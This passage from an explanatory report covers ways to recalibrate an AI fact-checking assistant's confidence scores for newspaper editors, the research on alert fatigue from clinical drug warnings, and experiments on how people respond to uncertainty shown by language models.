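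Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. Suppose the panel agrees with 30%, 50%, 40% and 80% of the claims in four equal groups, ordered by raw score. The two middle groups are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both 45%. The method can fit any rising shape, but with few labels it may fit chance differences as if they were real steps. Merging also creates ties between claims that had different raw scores.

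The designers should fit either method to "unclear" claims alone. In the earlier example, where the model's confidence is 0.8 on all 1,000 claims, a rule fitted to every claim would leave 0.8 unchanged because 80% of all the labels are right. A rule fitted only to the "unclear" claims would lower their confidence to 0.5, because half of those labels are right.

### Recalibration can't create a ranking

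Suppose the designers are choosing between two raw scores, A and B. Each is 0.7 for 100 of the 250 unclear claims, 0.8 for 50 and 0.9 for 100, but not for the same claims. The panel agrees with "unclear" on 125 of them.

| Raw score | Claims | Panel agrees (A) | A after recalibration | Panel agrees (B) | B after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 |
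| 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.8 |

On these claims, recalibration makes both scores perfectly calibrated. A never separated correct labels from wrong ones, so recalibration replaces its misleading values with the base rate of 0.5, which lowers its Brier score from 0.348 to 0.25. B's Brier score falls from 0.300 to 0.178. An editor who has time to check 100 labels will find 80 wrong ones if she starts with B's lowest group. With A she can only pick at random and should expect to find 50.

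A score can also rank claims backwards. If the panel agreed with 80 claims at 0.7 and only 20 at 0.9, isotonic regression would assign 0.5 to both groups and discard a useful signal. Platt scaling could keep the signal with a negative a. Backwards rankings could occur in practice, since Tomov and colleagues found that, on questions with evenly spread answers, many scores indicated more uncertainty where the true error was lower. The designers should therefore look at the raw table before choosing a method.

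### Adding an estimate of ambiguity

When neither signal ranks the unclear claims, the designers need another source of information. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used information about how humans had graded similar items. Their model marked 4,562 short answers to science questions as right or wrong and matched the human grade on 70.4% of them.

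They set aside 10% of the answers, grouped these by meaning and calculated the entropy of the human grades in each group, a measure of how mixed the grades were. Each new answer received the entropy of its nearest group as an estimate of ambiguity. A classifier then combined this estimate with self-reported certainty, agreement, token probabilities and answer length. They applied Platt scaling to every score.

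| Score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported certainty | 0.051 | 0.194 |
| Agreement | 0.029 | 0.186 |
| Hybrid without ambiguity | 0.066 | 0.172 |
| Hybrid with ambiguity | 0.044 | 0.138 |

Agreement has the lowest ECE but a worse Brier score than either hybrid. When the researchers left the 40% of answers with the lowest hybrid confidence to human graders, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%.

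The estimate may measure something other than ambiguity, because the grouping didn't account for which question each student was answering. The roughly 456 labeled answers came from a dataset with 197 questions, so a group could have mixed grades because similar wording was right for one question and wrong for another. The estimate still helped, and the newspaper could build a similar one from past claims that its panel has labeled.

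### Predicting ambiguity first, then error

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, start from the finding that uncertainty scores predict errors well on clear questions and poorly on ambiguous ones. They train one error predictor for each kind of question and a third model that estimates the probability a that a question is ambiguous. The combined error score is

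(1 − a) × score for clear questions + a × score for ambiguous questions.

High uncertainty can then count as a warning on a clear question and carry less weight on an ambiguous one. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, where many questions are ambiguous, and on TriviaQA, where most are clear.

| Input | AmbigQA, before | AmbigQA, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after |
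|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic energy | 0.392 | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.778 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.759 |
| All six scores together | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.787 | 0.795 |

Semantic energy is related to semantic entropy but uses the model's unnormalized output scores. Some individual scores gained more than 0.10, but the combination of all six gained little. With Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, it rose from 0.632 to 0.633. The published values may also be somewhat high, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results.

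Detecting the ambiguity is the hard part. On AmbigQA, the uncertainty scores of Llama-3.1-8B separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55, which fits the poor results Cole and colleagues had when they tried to spot ambiguous questions from a model's answers. Two internal representations, lists of numbers the model computes while it answers, reached 0.71 and 0.73. But on TriviaQA, where another model had supplied the ambiguity labels, they did no better than the uncertainty scores.

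The third model may also be detecting more than ambiguity. A correct ambiguity label would be the same for every clear question in AmbigQA, so it couldn't improve the ranking of those questions. But the predicted probability raised semantic entropy's PRR on them from 0.538 to 0.594, probably because it carries some information about how difficult a question is for the model. That helps find errors, but an editor shouldn't read the probability as a measure of vague wording.

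The researchers also tested a second design, which uses a single error predictor for all questions and adjusts its score by a multiple of the ambiguity probability. For the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has more than one valid answer, a predictor based on semantic entropy alone estimated a 73.8% chance that the answer was wrong. The second design estimated 0.0%, although the estimated probability of ambiguity was only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a clear question about sonnets. Staliūnaitė and colleagues evaluate how well their scores rank answers but not whether the scores are calibrated, so the newspaper would still have to recalibrate them.

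Their third dataset comes closest to the bridge claim. It contains yes-or-no questions from fact-checking sources, some with conflicting evidence. The combined PRR rose from 0.499 to 0.577 on this dataset, and reached 0.967 with the correct ambiguity labels, mostly because of the scoring. Both "yes" and "no" counted as right when the evidence conflicted, so the labels identified questions that the model could not get wrong. A claim-checker that must choose "unclear" when sources conflict can get those questions wrong. Qwen3-14B also made only eight errors on the 100 test questions.

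Designers who can't see a model's internal representations could estimate ambiguity from clarified versions of the input. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, use the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which may ask for a team or a player. If the model always names the same team for one reading and the same player for the other, the method attributes the variation to ambiguity because all of it is between readings. Variation within a reading indicates missing knowledge. The method compares answers by degree of similarity instead of sorting them into groups, and needs only repeated answers and a separate model that turns text into numbers. Its results depend on how well a model writes the clarifications.

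### Training the model to state a better number

Another repair changes the model itself. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to state in one reply the confidence implied by agreement among ten samples. Before training, the model gave nearly maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

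Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and turned the number of correct ones into a target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following a plan he had registered in advance, he trained the model only on questions where the most common answer was right. AUROC fell to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of when to state a low number.

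He then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. Because he made this change after seeing the first result, the second result needs independent replication.

The retrained model's confidence was almost always either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%. Recalibration could replace the two values with 22% and 77%, but it couldn't rank the claims within either group.

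The targets also differed from ordinary agreement because Cacioli counted correct answers rather than matching ones, which requires an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has perfect agreement but would get a target of 5%. Counting correct answers makes the targets better for training, but the newspaper could build them only for claims that a panel had already labeled.

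### Reading the internal signal

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, train a probe without changing the model's weights. The probe is a linear formula that predicts, from the model's internal representation of a question, how often the model will answer it correctly. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The direction that encodes accuracy in the model's internal representations was almost unrelated to the one that encodes stated confidence, which would explain how a model can contain a useful signal of its accuracy and still state its confidence inaccurately.

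Their correction has two steps:

1. The probe estimates the model's chance of answering the question correctly, and isotonic regression recalibrates the estimate.
2. While the model states its confidence, the software adds a "steering vector" to its internal numbers. The vector is the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence states, and the software sets its strength for each question so that the stated number should match the estimate.

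On mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for a Llama model, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The final confidence was an average over 50 steered replies to each question, so reproducing these results takes a lot of compute.

A product may not need the second step, because the confidence layer could show the probe's recalibrated estimate directly. Miao and Ungar don't compare the probe's calibration with that of the steered replies, so it isn't clear what steering adds beyond making the model state the number itself.

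The models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions had checkable answers. For the newspaper, the probe would have to be trained on the panel's labels instead. It might detect that the wording about the buses is vague, but it couldn't detect that the council's minutes exist if the search missed them.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single confidence with a set of labels. The editor might see "unclear or supported" next to a claim, with a promise that such sets contain the panel's label at least 90% of the time. The method works with any score that gives each label a confidence:

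1. Have the panel label n claims from the "unclear" category.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the assistant's confidence in the label that the panel chose. A large result means that the panel's label surprised the assistant.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new "unclear" claim, show every label with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

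With 99 labeled claims, q is the 90th result. If it is 0.85, the assistant shows every label with a confidence of 0.15 or more. The guarantee is

P(panel's label is in the set) ≥ 0.9.

It holds even if the confidences are badly calibrated, provided the new claims are like a random draw from the same source as the labeled ones. It might not hold if an election campaign brings in different claims.

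The method has to use only "unclear" claims here too. If it pools all 1,000 claims, the sets could contain the right label for 90% of claims overall but only 72% of the unclear ones, for example if they contain it for 720 of the 750 definite claims and 180 of the 250 unclear ones.

Even a separate fit guarantees coverage only on average over the group. Suppose the sets contain the panel's label for 195 of 200 claims with a normal search result, but for only 30 of 50 claims where the search missed a key record. Coverage is 225 out of 250, or 90%, but the editor would be wrong to place 90% confidence in the set for the stadium loan, because the percentage describes the procedure and is the same for every claim.

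Any ranking of the claims would have to come from differences in set size. If the underlying confidences don't separate the claims, the method usually needs large sets to meet its target. The guarantee still holds, but an editor who sees "supported, contradicted or unclear" next to most of her claims has no reason to check one before another.

### The access and labels that each repair needs

| Repair | Access to the model | Labels |
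|---|---|---|
| Average of self-report and agreement | At least two answers per claim | None to compute it |
| Platt scaling or isotonic regression | Any raw score | Panel labels on "unclear" claims |
| Hybrid with ambiguity from similar items | Repeated answers and token probabilities | Panel labels on a sample of claims |
| Separate error predictors for clear and ambiguous items | Token probabilities, and probably internal representations | Right-or-wrong labels and ambiguity labels |
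| Clarified versions of the input | Repeated answers | None to compute it |
| Retraining the stated number | Permission and tools to retrain | Questions with known answers |
| Probe and steering | Internal representations, which the software must also be able to change | Questions with known answers |
| Conformal prediction | A confidence for each label | Panel labels on "unclear" claims |

A newspaper that uses a commercial model usually can't use probes or steering. It can start by getting two answers per claim and averaging the two signals, then ask a panel to label some of the unclear claims. Before fitting anything, the designers should check whether the panel agrees more often with high-scoring claims than with low-scoring ones. If it doesn't, the money would be better spent on improving the search, or on separate labels for vague wording and conflicting sources, than on recalibration.

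## Why people stop heeding frequent warnings

Suppose the designers use the recalibrated confidence numbers to place uncertainty flags, visible marks on items that may be wrong or unsettled. A flag only helps if an editor acts on it, and experience in medicine suggests that she often won't. Software in many hospitals and clinics warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings as the warnings become frequent, repeated or uninformative.

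### Three possible causes

Some definitions of alert fatigue assume a cause. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) quotes one in which a physician who keeps seeing the same alert gradually becomes "desensitized" to it. Ancker and colleagues treat desensitization as only one possible cause, because different causes call for different fixes.

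An editor may miss flags that matter because she doesn't have the time or concentration to sort through them all. Fewer flags or less other work would help.

She may instead be desensitized. After months of seeing the same orange mark, she no longer notices it, even on a quiet day. A new design might get her attention again for a while.

Or she may have learned that most flags are false and reasonably decided that they aren't worth her time. A new color won't change that, because the problem is how often the flags are wrong.

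### What 230 flags contain

Suppose 50 of the assistant's 1,000 labels are wrong. A flag marks 80% of the wrong labels (its sensitivity), but also 20% of the right ones.

| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged labels, or 17%, are wrong. Researchers who study alarms call this share the positive predictive value. It depends on how common errors are as well as on how accurate the flag is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that even a very accurate alarm system can give mostly false alarms when the event it warns of is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, the same flag would mark 160 wrong labels and 160 right ones, so half the flags would be correct. When the assistant makes fewer errors and the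 flag stays the same, a smaller share of the flags are correct, and the editors have more reason to ignore them.

The number of errors that the editors catch also depends on their attention, meaning the share of flagged claims that they check:

errors caught = errors × sensitivity × attention.

Suppose there are 50 errors and a flag marks 80% of them. If readers check 20% of the flagged claims, they catch 50 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8 errors. If a narrower flag marks only 50% of the errors but readers check 80% of the claims it marks, they catch 50 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20.

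Suppose the narrower flag marks 4% of the right labels. It then appears on 63 claims, of which 25 (40%) are wrong. If editors check 80% of these, they check about 50 claims, close to the 46 they would check if they followed up on 20% of the original 230. At ten minutes a claim, either takes about a working day. Editors find more than twice as many errors with the narrower flag in nearly the same time, because a larger share of the claims they check are wrong. To find 20 errors with the original flag, they would have to check 115 claims, which takes about 19 hours.

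The formula assumes that editors are equally likely to check a flagged claim whether its label is right or wrong. If they can recognize and skip some false flags at a glance, they will catch more than 8 errors in 46 checks.

Ignoring a flag can also be the sensible choice. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of the check.

If correcting a printed mistake takes the editor 45 minutes and a check takes ten, she should check only when the chance of an error exceeds 10/45, or 22%. By that standard, she should follow the narrower flag but not the original one. A mistaken accusation of fraud could bring a libel suit, which would be much worse than 45 minutes of corrections, so she should check an accusation even if the chance of an error is 1%.

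### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In laboratory experiments, most people don't apply such a threshold. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all or none.

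Matching is usually inefficient. When 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who matches, by responding to a random 75% of them, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

If the newspaper's editors match, they will check 17% of the original flags and find about 7 errors, or check 40% of the narrower flags and find about 10. The narrower flag still leads them to more errors, but the 80% attention assumed in the earlier calculation may be too high. But according to Manzey and colleagues, Getty and colleagues found in 1995 that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and were clearly slower when only 25% were. Attention may therefore drop sharply between those figures, which would favor the narrower flag more than matching does.

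Editors can check the evidence behind a warning rather than just obey or ignore it. Manzey and colleagues tested how being able to check affects responses to alarms in four experiments with 256 participants, who monitored a simulated process while doing other tasks. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. When participants had no way to check, most left many alarms unanswered if half or fewer were true. When they could look up the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if looking it up took more effort. Adding another task made them ignore alarms again. A link from each flag to the conflicting sources should therefore help the editors, but perhaps not close to a deadline.

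People may also obey fewer warnings immediately because they are checking them first. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from many experiments in which people did two tasks at once. People more often followed alarms without checking when more of the alarms were true, and they checked more often when the automation was less reliable. For the newspaper, a flag should lead people to check.

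### Is there a minimum reliability?

A widely used estimate of how reliable a warning must be to be worth showing comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who compared people's performance with and without imperfect automated aids. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line relating that score to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

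Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with stricter criteria for selecting studies and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They estimated a crossover of 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only 2 of their 12 studies showed any harm from automation, and both came from the same research group. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues couldn't have estimated a crossover.

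Reliability here is the share of all cases that the aid handles correctly, including those where it correctly gives no warning. The newspaper's original flag marks 40 wrong labels and leaves 760 correct ones unmarked, so its reliability is 80% and it passes the test easily, although 83% of its flags are false. A flag that never appeared would score 95%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The software passed when they counted many cases where it correctly gave no warning, and failed when they counted none.

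They found no reliable relationship between performance and the share of alerts that were true. That doesn't contradict the experiments on matching, which measured whether people responded rather than how well they performed. A real effect could also easily be missed across 12 very different studies. But it means the literature offers no tested minimum for the share of flags that must be true, and the 70% figure is a poor substitute for one when a tool flags rare errors.

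### Reminders in everyday clinical work

Experiments last hours, but an editor may use the assistant for years. Ancker and colleagues studied longer use in the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug allergies and interactions. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

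Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate among clinicians. If a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, one who gets four would be expected to accept 14%. The first accepts an average of 0.6 reminders per visit and the second accepts 0.56. If the relationship is causal, adding a fourth reminder reduces the total number that clinicians act on.

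About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeats rose, by 10% for every five percentage points. Clinicians rejected 88% of repeats when they had rejected the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

These results fit overload only in part. Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. Those who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients differed in unrecorded ways. The effect of repeats also fits a reasonable response to uninformative warnings, since a clinician with a good reason to decline a reminder in March often still has that reason in June. Ancker and colleagues couldn't judge whether individual reminders were useful, so they used repetition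 as a stand-in. Their study was also observational, so the number of reminders may not have caused the difference.

A randomized trial of public health messages provides better evidence that volume matters. In 2013, Baseman and colleagues found that each additional message per week reduced the odds of recipients remembering a message's content by 41%, according to Ancker and colleagues. However, an influential review of drug alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Comparisons between hospitals may miss an effect because hospitals also differ in how useful their alerts are.

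### Does response fade with time?

If clinicians become desensitized, they should respond well to a new reminder at first, then less over time. Ancker and colleagues had enough data to follow six new reminders, and only one showed that pattern. It was a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and responses probably declined because some patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization.

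Other studies do find a decline. According to Ancker and colleagues, Embi and Leonard found in 2012 that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) covers 2.7 million drug alerts shown to 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital over 18 months. These alerts appeared as a line of text under the prescription and didn't interrupt the doctor's work. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them. The override rate started to climb after a year and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

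The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts. But the hospital's software also produced more alerts after the first year, so the study can't separate the effect of time from the effect of volume. There is therefore a stronger case for limiting the number and repetition of flags than for redesigning them every few months. The Seoul results also suggest that a newspaper shouldn't judge its flags by the first few weeks, and the designers have to avoid causing fatigue during the trial.

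### When an override is the right decision

Drug allergy alerts are the best-known example of high override rates. Légat and colleagues report a study of two large academic medical centers in which doctors overrode 83.3% of these alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The share they accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) reports that the override rate for opioid painkillers at two Boston hospitals reached 89.7% in 2013.

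Fatigue could explain this trend, but so could poor alerts. In the opioid data, 38.2% of the reactions didn't involve the immune system. Many were side effects such as an upset stomach, which a doctor may accept to treat severe pain.

In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) looked for signs that overrides were justified. In 2023, prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list; the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. A doctor who knows that a patient took the drug last month without trouble has better information than the alert is based on.

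The same data also suggest that prescribers dismissed alerts out of habit. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. When the records showed no earlier use of the drug, they still overrode 98.8%. These rates should have differed more if prescribers had weighed each alert. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expected the alerts and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss them. Many overrides were probably correct, but prescribers could have made them without reading the alert.

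Serious reactions are also rare, so most alerts are false even when the software works well. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* reports 18.6 cases of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, per 100,000 exposures to antimicrobial drugs at one institution. If software warned about only 1% of such exposures and caught every case, fewer than 2% of its warnings would be true.

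People can value warnings and still ignore them. Alshehri and Alanazi (2023) surveyed 106 hospital pharmacists for *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. They found that 85% thought the alerts helped prevent medication errors, while 88% agreed that important alerts went unheeded because there were so many. An editor who praises the flags in a questionnaire may also be skipping most of them.

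The newspaper's click records will have the same weakness as hospital override rates. An editor who dismisses the flag on the stadium loan after reading the council's minutes leaves the same record as one who dismisses it unread. The designers would need to know whether an editor opened the evidence and whether the flagged label was wrong.

### Calibrated flags that editors still ignore

Better calibration doesn't solve this problem, because a calibrated confidence layer can produce a great many flags that turn out to be false. If the confidence is the probability that a label is right, and the layer is perfectly calibrated, then

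share of flagged labels that are wrong = 1 − average confidence of flagged labels.

The original flag can produce mostly false warnings even when the layer's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the layer gives a confidence of 0.826 to 230 labels and 0.987 to the other 770, and flags everything below 0.9. Of these labels, 190 of the 230 and 760 of the 770 are right, so the confidence matches the accuracy in both groups. But 83% of the flags are false, as the confidence of 0.826 implies, so an editor who stops reading them has understood the numbers correctly.

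The difficulty is greater inside the "unclear" category, where many claims are uncertain. Suppose the confidences for the 250 unclear labels all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, average 0.5, and are perfectly calibrated. Any threshold above 0.6 flags all 250. Half of these flags are correct, compared with 17% for the original flag, but an editor who can check fifty claims a day needs five days to check them all. She will ignore most of the flags because there are too many.

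Some accurate flags also give her nothing to do. The flag on the bridge claim is accurate if it means "the evidence doesn't settle this claim", but she can't resolve the conflict between the traffic office and the university. After checking twenty claims like it, she may well skip the next flag, which could be the one on the stadium loan. A flag that specifies whether to search, ask the writer or report a dispute is more useful to her than an extra decimal place in the confidence score.

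The designers can reduce the number of flags by removing real uncertainty, for example with a search that finds the council's minutes. They can also improve the layer's resolution, so it separates the labels most likely to be wrong from the rest. Otherwise they have to decide which doubts the editors won't see.

### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to flag less. But replacing the original flag with the narrower one leaves 25 errors unmarked instead of 10, and more attention to the remaining flags will not recover the extra 15. The change helps only if attention rises by more than 60%, from 20% to above 32%, because the original flag's sensitivity is 1.6 times the narrower one's (0.8 versus 0.5).

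Removing irrelevant alerts may only partly restore attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts, which means the pharmacists accepted twice the share they had before but still rejected most alerts. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had presumably tolerated the drug. Even suppressing 70% would leave about 30,000 alerts a year, and prescribers were overriding 98.8% of such alerts.

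Suppressing repeated warnings does less harm. If five articles call the buses unreliable, the assistant could flag the wording once and apply the editor's decision to the others. Her decision may no longer hold if the evidence changes, for example with a new timetable or a correction to the council's minutes, so the assistant should then flag the wording again.

Designers can keep all the flags but sort them into tiers by urgency. Suppose they put 40 of the original 230 flags in an upper tier and the other 190 in a lower tier, and the editors check 80% of the upper tier and 10% of the lower. The editors then make 51 checks, close to the earlier 46.

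| | Errors in upper tier | Errors in lower tier | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer separates likely errors | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Layer can't separate them | 7 | 33 | 9 |

If the tiers separate errors well, editors catch more than twice the original 8. Otherwise, the only gain is the errors that the extra checks would have found anyway. In both cases, editors miss most of the errors in the lower tier because they take the label "less urgent" as a reason to skip it.

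Tiers can also be based on the harm an error would do, which doesn't require better confidence numbers. Alshehri and Alanazi report a comparison by Paterno and colleagues in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug interaction alerts where the software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% where it didn't. Because the rate was exactly 100%, the sorted system may have blocked those prescriptions, in which case the comparison would show that blocking works but not that tiers attract attention. A newspaper could require a second editor's approval for an unsettled accusation of fraud, but each such rule slows publication and would become a nuisance if it applied to every doubtful claim.

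Showing degrees of likelihood may help less than designers expect. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment that compared ordinary alarms with alarms showing four levels of likelihood. The extra levels improved performance only when the main task was difficult, and just six students took part. Experiments with readers of language models' answers are closer to the newspaper's case.

A limit on flags per page prevents editors from seeing a page covered in orange marks. It also forces the designers to rank the claims, since only the most important will be flagged. But errors often cluster, for instance when a writer has relied on one bad source. If a page contains ten doubtful claims and the limit is three, seven go unflagged, and the editor can't distinguish them from the claims the assistant is sure about.

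A daily limit of about fifty flags would suit the newspaper better, because it matches the time the editors have and lets an article with many doubtful claims use more of the allowance than a clean one. The assistant should also state how many doubtful claims it has left unflagged and offer a list of them. Most editors won't open the list on an ordinary day, but they will know that an unflagged claim may still be doubtful.

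## How readers respond to uncertainty shown by language models

Hospital alerts and laboratory alarms give only an indirect idea of what an editor will do when the assistant marks a claim as doubtful. Several experiments come closer, because they gave people a language model's answers with some sign of uncertainty attached. Between them they measure four outcomes:

- Trust is what people report about the system, for example whether they would want to use it.
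- Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's.
- Checking is how often people open a source or run their own search.
- Accuracy is how often their final answer is right.

Readers' trust, agreement and accuracy can change independently. Readers may say they distrust a system and still copy its answers, and agreeing with it less often makes them less accurate if the answers they reject were right. The newspaper needs accuracy, and it needs checking mainly to achieve that.

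### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer unaided. All of them could search the web. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant that was right on four of the eight questions. The first of these three groups saw answers that never expressed doubt. In the second, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

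| Outcome | No AI | AI without doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Checking: reported own web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people reliably trusted it less, agreed with it less and answered more accurately than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal expressions of doubt had no reliable effect on any of the four outcomes at this level. People did best without the AI, which isn't surprising because it was wrong half the time. If the AI were more accurate, expressing doubt would prevent fewer errors.

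In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unmarked answers and 70.9% of the marked ones. In the first-person group the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a gap that could be due to chance. First-person doubt seems to have done better overall because it also made people warier of unmarked answers. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, the first-person group was still right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the impersonal group and 33.0% for people who never saw any doubt. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it matters for the newspaper because a flag should direct the editor to particular claims, and she doesn't have time to be suspicious of all 1,000.

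Kim and colleagues placed the phrases at random, so a phrase did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. Their figures for the impersonal group allow a rough estimate of the effect of better placement.

| | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

If the phrase appeared on all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, and people reacted to it the same way, accuracy would be (94.8 + 48.0) / 2, or about 71%. If it appeared only on the right answers, accuracy would be (83.1 + 32.8) / 2, or 58%. The phrase could therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how well the confidence layer separates right answers from wrong ones.

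The wording also affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 51.5% of the impersonal group cited conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of the first-person group. Only 7.4% of the impersonal group cited the AI's limitations, compared with 20.7% of the first-person group. "It's not clear" would therefore suit the bridge claim, where the sources conflict, but it could mislead an editor about the stadium loan, where the assistant failed to find the minutes.

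The evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to check answers marked as uncertain. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34.1% of marked answers and 23.0% of unmarked ones, but they didn't click the assistant's links more often for the marked ones. Participants also overstated how much they read. Depending on the group, they said they had relied on the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, while the logs recorded a click for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as relying on the source.

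### Marking the whole answer, its steps or its words

A long answer can be sound in one sentence and doubtful in the next, so designers may want to show where the doubt lies. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, most of them graduates, and a similar set of eight medical questions. The AI was again right on half. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty, and three groups of 48 saw one of these displays:

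- a bar with one percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the reasoning steps, with a percentage for each step and a label showing whether it supported or attacked the main claim
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had been less certain of the word

| Outcome | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
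| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Word-level shading made people agree with the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and didn't improve accuracy. One plausible reason is that the shading measures how predictable each word was rather than whether the sentence is true. Most words in a fluent answer are easy for the model to predict, so most of the text stays unshaded, and readers may take that as a sign that it is correct.

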